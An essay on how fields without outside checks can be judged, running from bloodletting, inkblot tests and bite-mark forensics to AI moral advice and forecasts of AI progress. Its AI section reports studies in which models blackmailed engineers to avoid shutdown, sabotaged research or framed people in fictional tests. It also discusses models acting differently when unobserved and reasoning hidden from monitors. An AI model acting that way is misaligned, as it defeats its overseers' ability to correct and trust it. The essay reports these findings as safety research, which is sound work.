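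Bloodletting had visible effects that looked like success. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, an 1836 review of new French research, describes an earlier outbreak of eye inflammation in the army. Doctors often bled soldiers until they fainted, taking nearly two litres of blood. The red eyes turned white during the faint, then filled with blood again when the soldier came round. Doctors also didn't count failures against the treatment. If a patient was no better after one bleeding, they concluded that they had taken too little blood and bled him again.

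Many patients who were bled would have recovered anyway. Doctors could see who got better after bleeding but not what would have happened without it, so they were learning in a wicked environment, where feedback is missing or misleading. They could have left some patients unbled for comparison, but a doctor who believed in the treatment would have thought it cruel to withhold it.

Pierre Louis, a Paris physician who doubted Broussais, began to count cases. Among 77 pneumonia patients who had been healthy before they fell ill, he compared those first bled during the first four days of illness with those first bled later.

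| First bleeding | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–4 | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Days 5–9 | 36 | 9 (25%) |

Early bleeding seemed to shorten pneumonia by about three days, but more of the patients who received it died. Louis called the deaths "startling and apparently absurd". His figures don't prove that bleeding killed anyone. Patients over fifty were more common among those bled on the first day, and those bled later had all already survived four days of the illness. The gap in deaths could also be due to chance. Most importantly, Louis had no unbled patients for comparison. His count did show that any benefit of early bleeding was too small to be obvious, contrary to what doctors had believed. Even Louis went on recommending it for severe cases.

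Later doctors compared bleeding with no bleeding and got conflicting answers. *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia*, a report from 1853, describes 750 patients whom Joseph Dietl's hospital in Vienna treated without bleeding. Of these, 69 died, or 9%, compared with 35% of Louis's patients. But Wunderlich, in *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857), reported the opposite from Leipzig, where 6% of bled patients died, compared with 17% of those who had lost no blood. The doctors in Leipzig may have chosen to bleed stronger patients. Counting deaths could correct for doctors' selective memories, but it could not correct for how they chose which patients to bleed.

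Assigning the treatment at random would have solved this problem, and the idea was already two centuries old. *The ‘bloody Moloch’* recounts that around 1643 the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont challenged traditional doctors to divide fever patients into two groups by lot and treat one with bleeding and the other without.

It is unclear how much any of these figures changed practice. *Therapeutic explanation and the Edinburgh bloodletting controversy* points out that Edinburgh doctors had been bleeding patients much less since the early 1830s, about twenty years before they argued publicly about whether it worked. Elsewhere, support for bleeding continued despite the evidence against it. Thomas (2014) found that a famous medical textbook still described it as appropriate for pneumonia in 1942. Doctors still use it today, but only for a few conditions.

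### Projective psychological tests

In a projective test, a psychologist interprets what a patient sees in an inkblot or draws on a blank page. Many American clinicians in the 1960s used the Draw-a-Person test and believed, for example, that patients who drew unusual eyes were suspicious of other people. Controlled studies had mostly failed to find such links, but clinicians said they saw them in their own patients.

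In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman investigated why. They first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with each of six problems. Then they showed 45 drawings to undergraduates who knew nothing about the test. Each drawing came with a description of its artist's supposed problems, and the Chapmans had paired the two so that no feature went with any problem. The students still reported many of the same links as the clinicians, such as that suspicious people drew unusual eyes and that people worried about their intelligence drew large heads. They kept reporting such links even when they viewed the drawings repeatedly and were offered a cash prize for accuracy.

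The Chapmans followed this in 1969 with a study of inkblots and male homosexuality, which American psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. Clinicians mostly named signs that research had not supported, such as seeing women's clothing in a blot. They rarely named the two signs that had some support, one of which was seeing a monster in a particular blot. Students who looked at invented cases also found the unsupported signs. They overlooked the two supported signs even when the Chapmans had paired them with homosexuality every time they appeared.

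The clinicians had training, years of cases and colleagues who agreed with them. But the students reached the same conclusions in one sitting, from an everyday association between eyes and suspicion. People remember cases that fit such an association better than cases that don't, so experience seems to confirm it. Agreement between colleagues is also nearly useless as evidence, because they would have agreed whether or not the link was real.

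The Chapmans could expose the error only because they had made up the cases and so knew there was nothing to find. Some ways of scoring inkblots, especially for signs of disordered thinking, have done better in later research, so the Chapmans' results don't show that every projective test is invalid.

### Hair and bite-mark comparison

For most of the twentieth century, forensic examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries whether a hair from a crime scene matched the defendant's. In 2015 the FBI and the US Justice Department, working with two groups that represent defendants, published the first results of a review, covering 268 trials in which FBI examiners gave evidence against the defendant. In 257 of them, or 96%, the examiners had made statements that went beyond what the science supported. Defendants were sentenced to death in 35 of the trials, and examiners had made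 such statements in 33 of those.

The review judged what examiners said in court, so its 96% figure doesn't measure how often they matched a hair to the wrong person. A 2002 study by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle is a better guide to that. It used DNA to recheck 80 hairs that examiners had matched by microscope, and nine of them, or 11%, had come from someone else. The method had some value, since a mismatch could clear a suspect and most matches survived the check. But an examiner who called a match nearly certain was badly misleading the jury. At Santae Tribble's trial in Washington, the prosecutor suggested that the chance of a hair belonging to anyone else might be one in ten million. DNA tests in 2012 showed that none of the hairs was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

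Bite-mark examiners compared a suspect's teeth with marks on a victim's skin. A California court accepted such evidence in 1975, and other courts then accepted it too, citing earlier decisions. In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after an expert said his teeth matched a bite. He spent ten years in prison, some of them on death row, before DNA evidence implicated another man.

Three official reviews have since found that bite-mark analysis lacks scientific support. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences found no scientific support for identifying one person from a bite mark to the exclusion of everyone else. In 2016 a council of presidential advisers concluded that the method was far from meeting scientific standards. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that research did not support the method's basic assumptions, including that skin records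 the pattern of teeth accurately. Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty also found that examiners often disagree with one another. They showed certified examiners 100 cases and first asked whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite. The examiners were unanimous in only four cases.

Judges and juries could not check a match, which is why they had asked for an expert. The examiners got almost no useful feedback either. Their own evidence helped bring about the convictions that seemed to prove their matches right, much as the New York doctor infected the patients whose typhoid he predicted. The FBI also trained hundreds of state and local examiners in hair comparison, so its mistakes spread to people who seemed to be confirming them. The check finally came from DNA analysis, which scientists had developed for other purposes.

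### Whether experts know who among them is best

A self-certifying community relies on its members to recognise the best judges among them. Even scientists who work with checkable facts may be poor at this. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 specialists at six workshops, in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. The participants briefly described their careers, rated themselves and one another, and then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field.

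People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.85 overall), even in workshops where most people were strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. Highly rated people tended to have more years of experience. But there was no statistically significant link between people's ratings and the accuracy of their answers in any of the six workshops.

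Reputation may still have some value, because each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and a handful of questions, and could easily have missed a modest link between reputation and accuracy. In four of the six, the better-regarded people did somewhat better on their first answers, and the average correlation over all six was about 0.18 in their favour. That is far too weak to justify how confidently the participants ranked one another. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the most accurate people is to test them. Structured discussion may be a partial remedy, since the group's average answer afterwards was generally at least as good as that of its most respected member. But these participants' knowledge came from fields with outside checks, and the same discussion among astrologers might only have made their answers more alike.

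### What the known failures leave out

These histories are a biased sample. People know that astrologers, bleeders, clinicians and bite-mark examiners were wrong because each group made claims about something that outsiders eventually found a way to check, such as when a person was born or whose hair was found. If nobody finds such a test for a field, historians can't count its mistakes. Historians also have more reason to write about a spectacular failure than about a craft whose untested methods turned out to be sound.

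Suppose 100 communities have no outside check, and a test later becomes possible for ten of them and shows that eight were wrong. We can't infer that about 72 of the other 90 are also wrong, because the ten may not be typical. If outsiders tested them because they already looked suspicious, most of the others could be sound. But the ten may instead have been easier to test because their claims were simple and concrete. The others may then have had even less chance to correct themselves and could be worse. We can't tell from the eight failures which explanation is right.

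The failures do show that several familiar signs of expertise can exist without it. Long training, shared textbooks, confident practitioners and grateful clients were all present in at least one of these fields. Astrologers, like mathematicians, have a long tradition and shared textbooks. By Goldman's standard, such signs should therefore do little to raise confidence in ethicists or art critics, but these four cases are no reason to think that either group is wrong.

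The cases also differ in how much an outsider could have learned without knowing the right answers. Astrologers and bite-mark examiners disagreed with one another when they judged the same material separately, so comparing their answers would have exposed many mistakes. The same comparison would have made the clinicians who looked for unusual eyes seem trustworthy, because they agreed. Agreement within a field therefore doesn't show whether its members are right, and the same is true within one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers.

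### Sound practices that lacked a test

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good judgment because nobody has proved it right. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because the drugs could be dangerous and partly because many believed a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain. Parents and nurses who thought a crying baby was in pain could not prove it, because a baby can't describe what it feels.

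In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a randomised trial with premature babies who needed an operation near the heart. All the babies received the usual muscle relaxant and nitrous oxide, and half also received fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. The babies not given fentanyl had much stronger hormonal stress reactions and more complications after surgery. The trial did not measure pain directly, but it showed that the painkiller protected the babies' health, and more doctors began giving newborns proper pain relief. People discovered this mistake, too, only because someone found a way to test it, and nobody knows how many other sound practices people have rejected for lack of a test.

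## Whether anyone can check how an AI extends human values to new cases

An AI system that gives moral advice learns from people's judgments of familiar cases and must extend them to cases nobody has judged, a process called value generalization. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early example, MedEthEx, a program meant to advise doctors. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. She rated how strongly each possible response involved four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and said which response was right. The program then searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts and used it to predict her verdicts on new cases.

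More than one rule can usually explain the same verdicts. In this example, which uses invented figures, a doctor can accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade him. An ethicist rates, on a scale from 0 to 3, both the patient's claim to decide for himself and the harm that treatment would prevent.

| Case | Claim to decide | Harm prevented | Ethicist's verdict | Rule A: follow the higher rating | Rule B: accept if the claim is 2 or more |
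|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Persuade | Persuade | Persuade |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| New | 2 | 3 | None yet | Persuade | Accept |

Both rules fit everything the ethicist has said, but they give different answers for the next patient. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two language models with identical final training can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they learned from beforehand.

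Someone who asks whether a model has generalized well could mean any of three things:

1. Does it act in new cases as its developers intended?
2. Would people endorse its answer after reflection?
3. Is its answer right?

MedEthEx might predict its ethicist's judgments perfectly even if she would revise them after meeting more patients. She might also be wrong and never revise them.

### Whether the model does what its developers intended

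The makers of MedEthEx could have tested its predictions by showing the ethicist new cases and comparing her verdicts with the program's, without having to decide whether she was right. Developers of language models can run similar tests, using their own intentions as the standard.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers who were about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Anthropic's older Claude models. The main test used three scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

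| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this training | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | About 1% or less |

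The advice conversations were effective with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptations. This surprised the researchers because the model only discussed users' dilemmas in those conversations, but in the test it faced a dilemma itself and could act.

The two kinds of training differed more outside the test. The model trained on advice did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail results would have missed this.

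Good reasons in the training examples seemed to matter as much as good behaviour. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over to new situations but much of it doesn't, and developers currently have to run tests to find out which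 does.

Such tests work best when people agree on what counts as failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not trained against, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They warn that an AI researcher's errors could pass unnoticed on tasks that only human judgment can score.

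Some situations are also too dangerous to use as tests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully turn against the people in charge of it (*Giving AIs safe motivations*, 2025). Developers have to predict a model's behaviour in these situations from its behaviour when it can do no harm. If the model can tell the difference, its good behaviour in the safe cases is weaker evidence. Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

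Developers may also have no intended answer for the model to match. Everyone at Anthropic presumably agrees that Claude should not blackmail engineers, but they may not agree on what it should tell the daughter whose father has dementia, and many of them will never have thought about it.

### What people would endorse after reflection

One proposal for such cases is that an AI should do what people would want if they had thought the matter through. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, a powerful AI would work out and act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

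Having an AI follow people's idealized values is attractive because their present mistakes need not become permanent. An AI trained on the verdicts of a slaveholding town would learn to approve of slavery. But the townspeople might have rejected slavery if they had known that their beliefs about race were false, and an AI that followed their idealized values would then reject it too.

Researchers can partly check how an AI extends human values to new cases by giving people the relevant facts, the best arguments on each side and a week to think, then asking whether they accept the AI's answer. The ethicist who trained MedEthEx could check its predictions the same way. But nobody can give her complete information or a thousand years to consider it, so researchers can only guess what she would think under ideal conditions.

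Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is always a fact to guess at, because there are many ways to idealize a person, and they may produce different values. If the ethicist spent a year talking to patients whose doctors overruled them, she might come to care more about autonomy. If she spent the year with families of patients who refused treatment and died, she might come to care more about preventing harm. In either case, she would know more than she does now. If she spent a year on each, the order might affect which values she ended up with.

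She can't ask her ideal self which year to choose, because each choice leads to a different ideal self. She might be able to choose using her present values, but those are the values she hoped to improve. Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying forever to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and must partly create themselves, often here and now.

His objection matters only where different idealizations give different answers, and on some questions they may not. It is hard to think of a way of learning more about slavery that would leave most people in favour of it. On harder questions, there is some reason to expect the answers to differ. The order in which philosophers read the boxcar cases changed their verdicts, and telling them to stop and reflect didn't help. The order in which someone reads the arguments about euthanasia could similarly change their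 conclusion.

Researchers could test whether people's endorsement depends on how they reflect by asking separate groups to reflect in different ways. If the groups reached the same view, developers would have some reason to think the method didn't matter, although the groups might still share a prejudice. If they reached different views, developers would have to decide whose reflection counted. MedEthEx avoided this problem by learning from one person. It needed a single definite verdict on each case, so it could not have learned from two ethicists who disagreed.

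The test would also fail if the AI being tested supplied the arguments. A persuasive system could convince people of any answer it gave, much as the New York doctor gave patients the typhoid he had predicted.

### Why high ratings do not show that AI advice is right

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment comparing advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

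An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), found a similar preference. In it, 299 American adults rated explanations of why certain actions were wrong or acceptable, without being told who had written them. They rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by people. However, the human explanations came from undergraduates, and there were only ten pairs of answers.

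These experiments measured perceived expertise, as the title of Dillion's paper indicates. Like Nguyen's partial experts, the readers could rely only on their own moral judgment, and the ratings can't show whether that judgment was good.

Readers may also be responding to the writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that the model's style explains its high scores. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots better at producing answers that people rate highly. Appiah was writing a newspaper column, which also has to interest readers who don't have the problem being discussed.

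A better experiment would have the same model write equally polished advice for the opposite course of action. If readers rated both versions highly, their ratings would mostly reflect the prose. If they clearly preferred one, they would be responding to what it recommended, though that recommendation could still be wrong.

Outcomes, Riaz's test for human advisers, might provide a better check, because a chatbot advises far more people than any village elder. A company could easily follow up thousands of consenting users, enough to detect even a small benefit from good advice, and compare them with similar people who got different advice. But adding more users would not help where wrongdoing benefits the person who does it, since the man who painted over the damp would report that the chatbot's advice had worked very well.

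Nobody can show that a model's answer to a contested question is right unless ethics has the kind of independent check McGrath looked for and didn't find. A model's confidence doesn't show this either, since it can be as high for political opinions as for school maths. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that claims about artificial moral experts assume both that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it.

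### The case for relying on models' moral judgment

Some researchers think models already judge moral questions better than most people. In Scientific American's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff calls models' ability to evaluate moral situations superhuman. His reason is that a person can read only so many books, while a language model "basically knows the Internet". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tells the magazine that people should be skeptical of such studies because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

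In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, imagines choosing between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human. He calls it "a pretty close call" and says he would probably pick Claude, depending on the details. His opinion is informed, and he remains very worried about future models, but nobody can observe either set of extrapolated values to check it.

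Hagendorff's point about reading is a good reason to consult a model. It may have accurate information about the law, the medical facts and how hundreds of other families described the same decision. Trusting it on those matters is what McGrath calls impure deference, and people can check much of that information. Wide reading is weaker evidence that a model gives each consideration the right weight, because the writing it learned from contains many views on how much each should count, including those of slaveholders.

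Sliwa's reply to McGrath also counts in favor of AI models, because the lack of an outside check is not by itself a reason to prefer people's moral judgment to an AI's.

A bolder argument is that people should eventually hand over decisions to AI. It became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show that they are safer.

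The comparison works for cars because crashes are an outside check. Anyone can count them, and people with different values agree that fewer is better. It works for many medical treatments too. It doesn't work for decisions such as how much a country should spend on the old rather than the young, because no agreed measure would show that the AI had decided better.

### The case for keeping decisions with people

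Mills reported that executives at other companies objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives or safety depend on. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

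Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) writes that Amodei said the Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. He opposes the first. His view of the second is mixed, because automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives but might need limits, especially where AI builds the next generation of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

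Amodei's main argument would apply even if people were not the better judges. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and compared the question with old arguments about autocracy. An autocrat might decide faster than a parliament, but that would not justify giving him power. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* likewise treats political legitimacy as a separate challenge from justifying the AI's answers. A hospital that let a model set its policy on refusing treatment would owe its patients an explanation of why that model's values should govern them, and a good average rating from 900 strangers would not be enough.

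An AI's moral mistakes may also be harder to correct than human ones. One model may advise millions of people, and if it has a moral blind spot, all of them get the same bad advice. People share blind spots too, and human governments protected slavery for centuries. But abolitionists could argue with their neighbours, publish, vote and eventually change the law. If AI systems made the laws, reformers would have to change the systems' values, and might have no means of doing so.

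The daughter could still ask the model for considerations she had missed and then decide for herself, which is how Lackey thinks people should use experts. This protects her only if she keeps using her own judgment, and someone who finds the advice convincing every time may stop doing so.

The company leaders disagree less than their statements suggest. Castro points out that Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's stated position. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

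Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is useful but hard to apply. A program that assigns intensive-care beds completes a task, and doctors can check how many of its patients survive. But it also has to decide whether a young patient should come before an old one who has waited longer, and doctors can't tell from survival figures whether that decision was right.

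## What feedback long-term AI strategy can get before the outcome is decided

Someone who advises an AI company to slow down makes several claims, and people can check some of them much sooner than others.

| Part of the advice | Example | Feedback before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that come due soon | AI will win a gold medal at the maths olympiad by 2025 | Clear, within months or years |
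| What a policy causes | A six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI by three days | Partial, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |
| A final outcome that happens once | AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | None |

Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, strategists can learn properly only from the first kind of claim. For the third kind, even the outcome may be weak evidence of who judged well. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%. The first then gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so if humanity survives, the odds shift in the second adviser's favour by a factor of only about 1.1.

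### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

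The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's computer model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is delayed.

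Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose six weeks to its rivals while AI as a whole arrives only three days later than it otherwise would have. The three-day figure also doesn't measure whether Anthropic used the time to make its model safer, which was the main purpose.

Anthropic can observe some of the facts behind the estimate, such as when training starts and how many people have changed jobs. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word. One reader, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Inspectors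 inside the company could answer that question.

Other inputs, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, are harder to measure. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which AI tools from early 2025 made open-source developers slower. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed.

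The model also requires an estimate of how capable AI must become before it can replace a company's programmers. The forecasters have measured progress partly by the length of software task that AI can usually complete, counted in the time a person would take. Anyone with the right tests can measure this length today, but nobody knows what length is enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required length from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the length AI can complete doubles every four months, as he estimated, this change alone moves the forecast date for replacing programmers forward by about six months.

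Such errors may largely cancel out when forecasters compare a simulation that includes the delay with one that doesn't, since both use the same assumptions. But a mistake about how research works would also affect the difference between the two results. For example, if researchers depend more on newly pretrained models than the simulation assumes, the effect of the delay could amount to weeks.

No later observation will settle whether delaying training postponed a dangerous model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started training in November. If a dangerous model appears on 10 June 2028, nobody will know whether it would have appeared on 7 June without the delay. Comparing companies that delayed with companies that didn't would help only a little. Companies choose when to delay, much as doctors chose which pneumonia patients to bleed, so the two groups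 may differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

A second estimate is useful only if it is independent of the first. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects that a 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result shows what follows from the model's assumptions but doesn't test whether those assumptions are true.

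It is also hard to tell whether a larger policy has worked. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and supposes that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. If governments followed the plan and 2030 passed without superintelligence, supporters would credit the plan, while sceptics could say that superintelligence was never that close.

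### How well people forecast years ahead

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described about two decades of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended current trends. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts approached five years ahead.

Skilled forecasters do much better over shorter periods. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year government tournament in 2011 and won, beating even intelligence analysts. They won partly by putting their best volunteers, the superforecasters, into teams. But most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year.

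A 2023 study by Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues is more encouraging about long-term forecasting. It scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Over longer periods, accuracy also fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage. But these subjects change slowly, so a forecaster can do well by expecting little change, whereas people who worry about AI expect a sudden, unprecedented change.

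The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that began in 2022 between superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' estimates stayed far apart. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, can't show which group is right.

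Estimates of this kind also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the form of the question, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events. People whose answers shift that much probably have no firm estimate to report.

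### Whether early accuracy shows who is right later

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared accuracy on these questions with beliefs about long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. People who thought extinction likely had done about as well at short-term forecasting as people who thought it very unlikely.

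The result is weaker than it sounds, because the forecasters' scores were so close. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so nearly everyone got them right. With so few informative questions, the study could easily have missed a real link.

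On AI, though, the experts did better. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

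Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the four results as independent. All four happened mainly because language models improved faster than people expected, so the strength of the combined evidence is closer to one of these ratios than to their product. The evidence is also about the speed of AI progress, and someone who is right about that can still be wrong about the danger.

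Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar ranking from 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But these leaders disagree about strategy, so predicting the speed of progress well isn't enough to make someone a good strategist.

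Amodei and Lifland both expect very rapid progress, but Amodei thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried also expect human-level AI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Tests of what models can do today won't show whether these people or the pessimists are right. The speed of discovery in fields such as batteries and robotics might, but by the time it does, there may be little time left to act.

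People who disagree can look together for questions whose answers will come early and would change their minds. Twenty-two participants tried this in another exercise run by the institute. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found, due by 2030, to narrow this roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

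### How the AI 2027 scenario has done

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. They included many predictions with numbers and dates so that people could check them.

When the AI 2027 team graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026, it estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. AI systems scored 74.5% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later added that, with data up to July, the pace of progress was closer to 75% of the predicted speed.

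The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions that could be checked and found wrong, but even grading them numerically involves judgment. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75% or 84%. On one measure, AI was slightly ahead of schedule when compared with the group's calculations, or a third behind when compared with an erroneous graph the group had published.

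Nine months later the situation had reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. They considered several explanations for the error but couldn't settle on one.

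The forecasters openly changed their minds when they got surprising evidence, as good forecasters should. But the model that didn't predict the speed-up comes from the same family as the one used to value Anthropic's delay at 2 to 3 days. They discovered their error because METR could measure some trace of the speed of research, whereas a similar error about the effect of the delay would leave nothing to measure.

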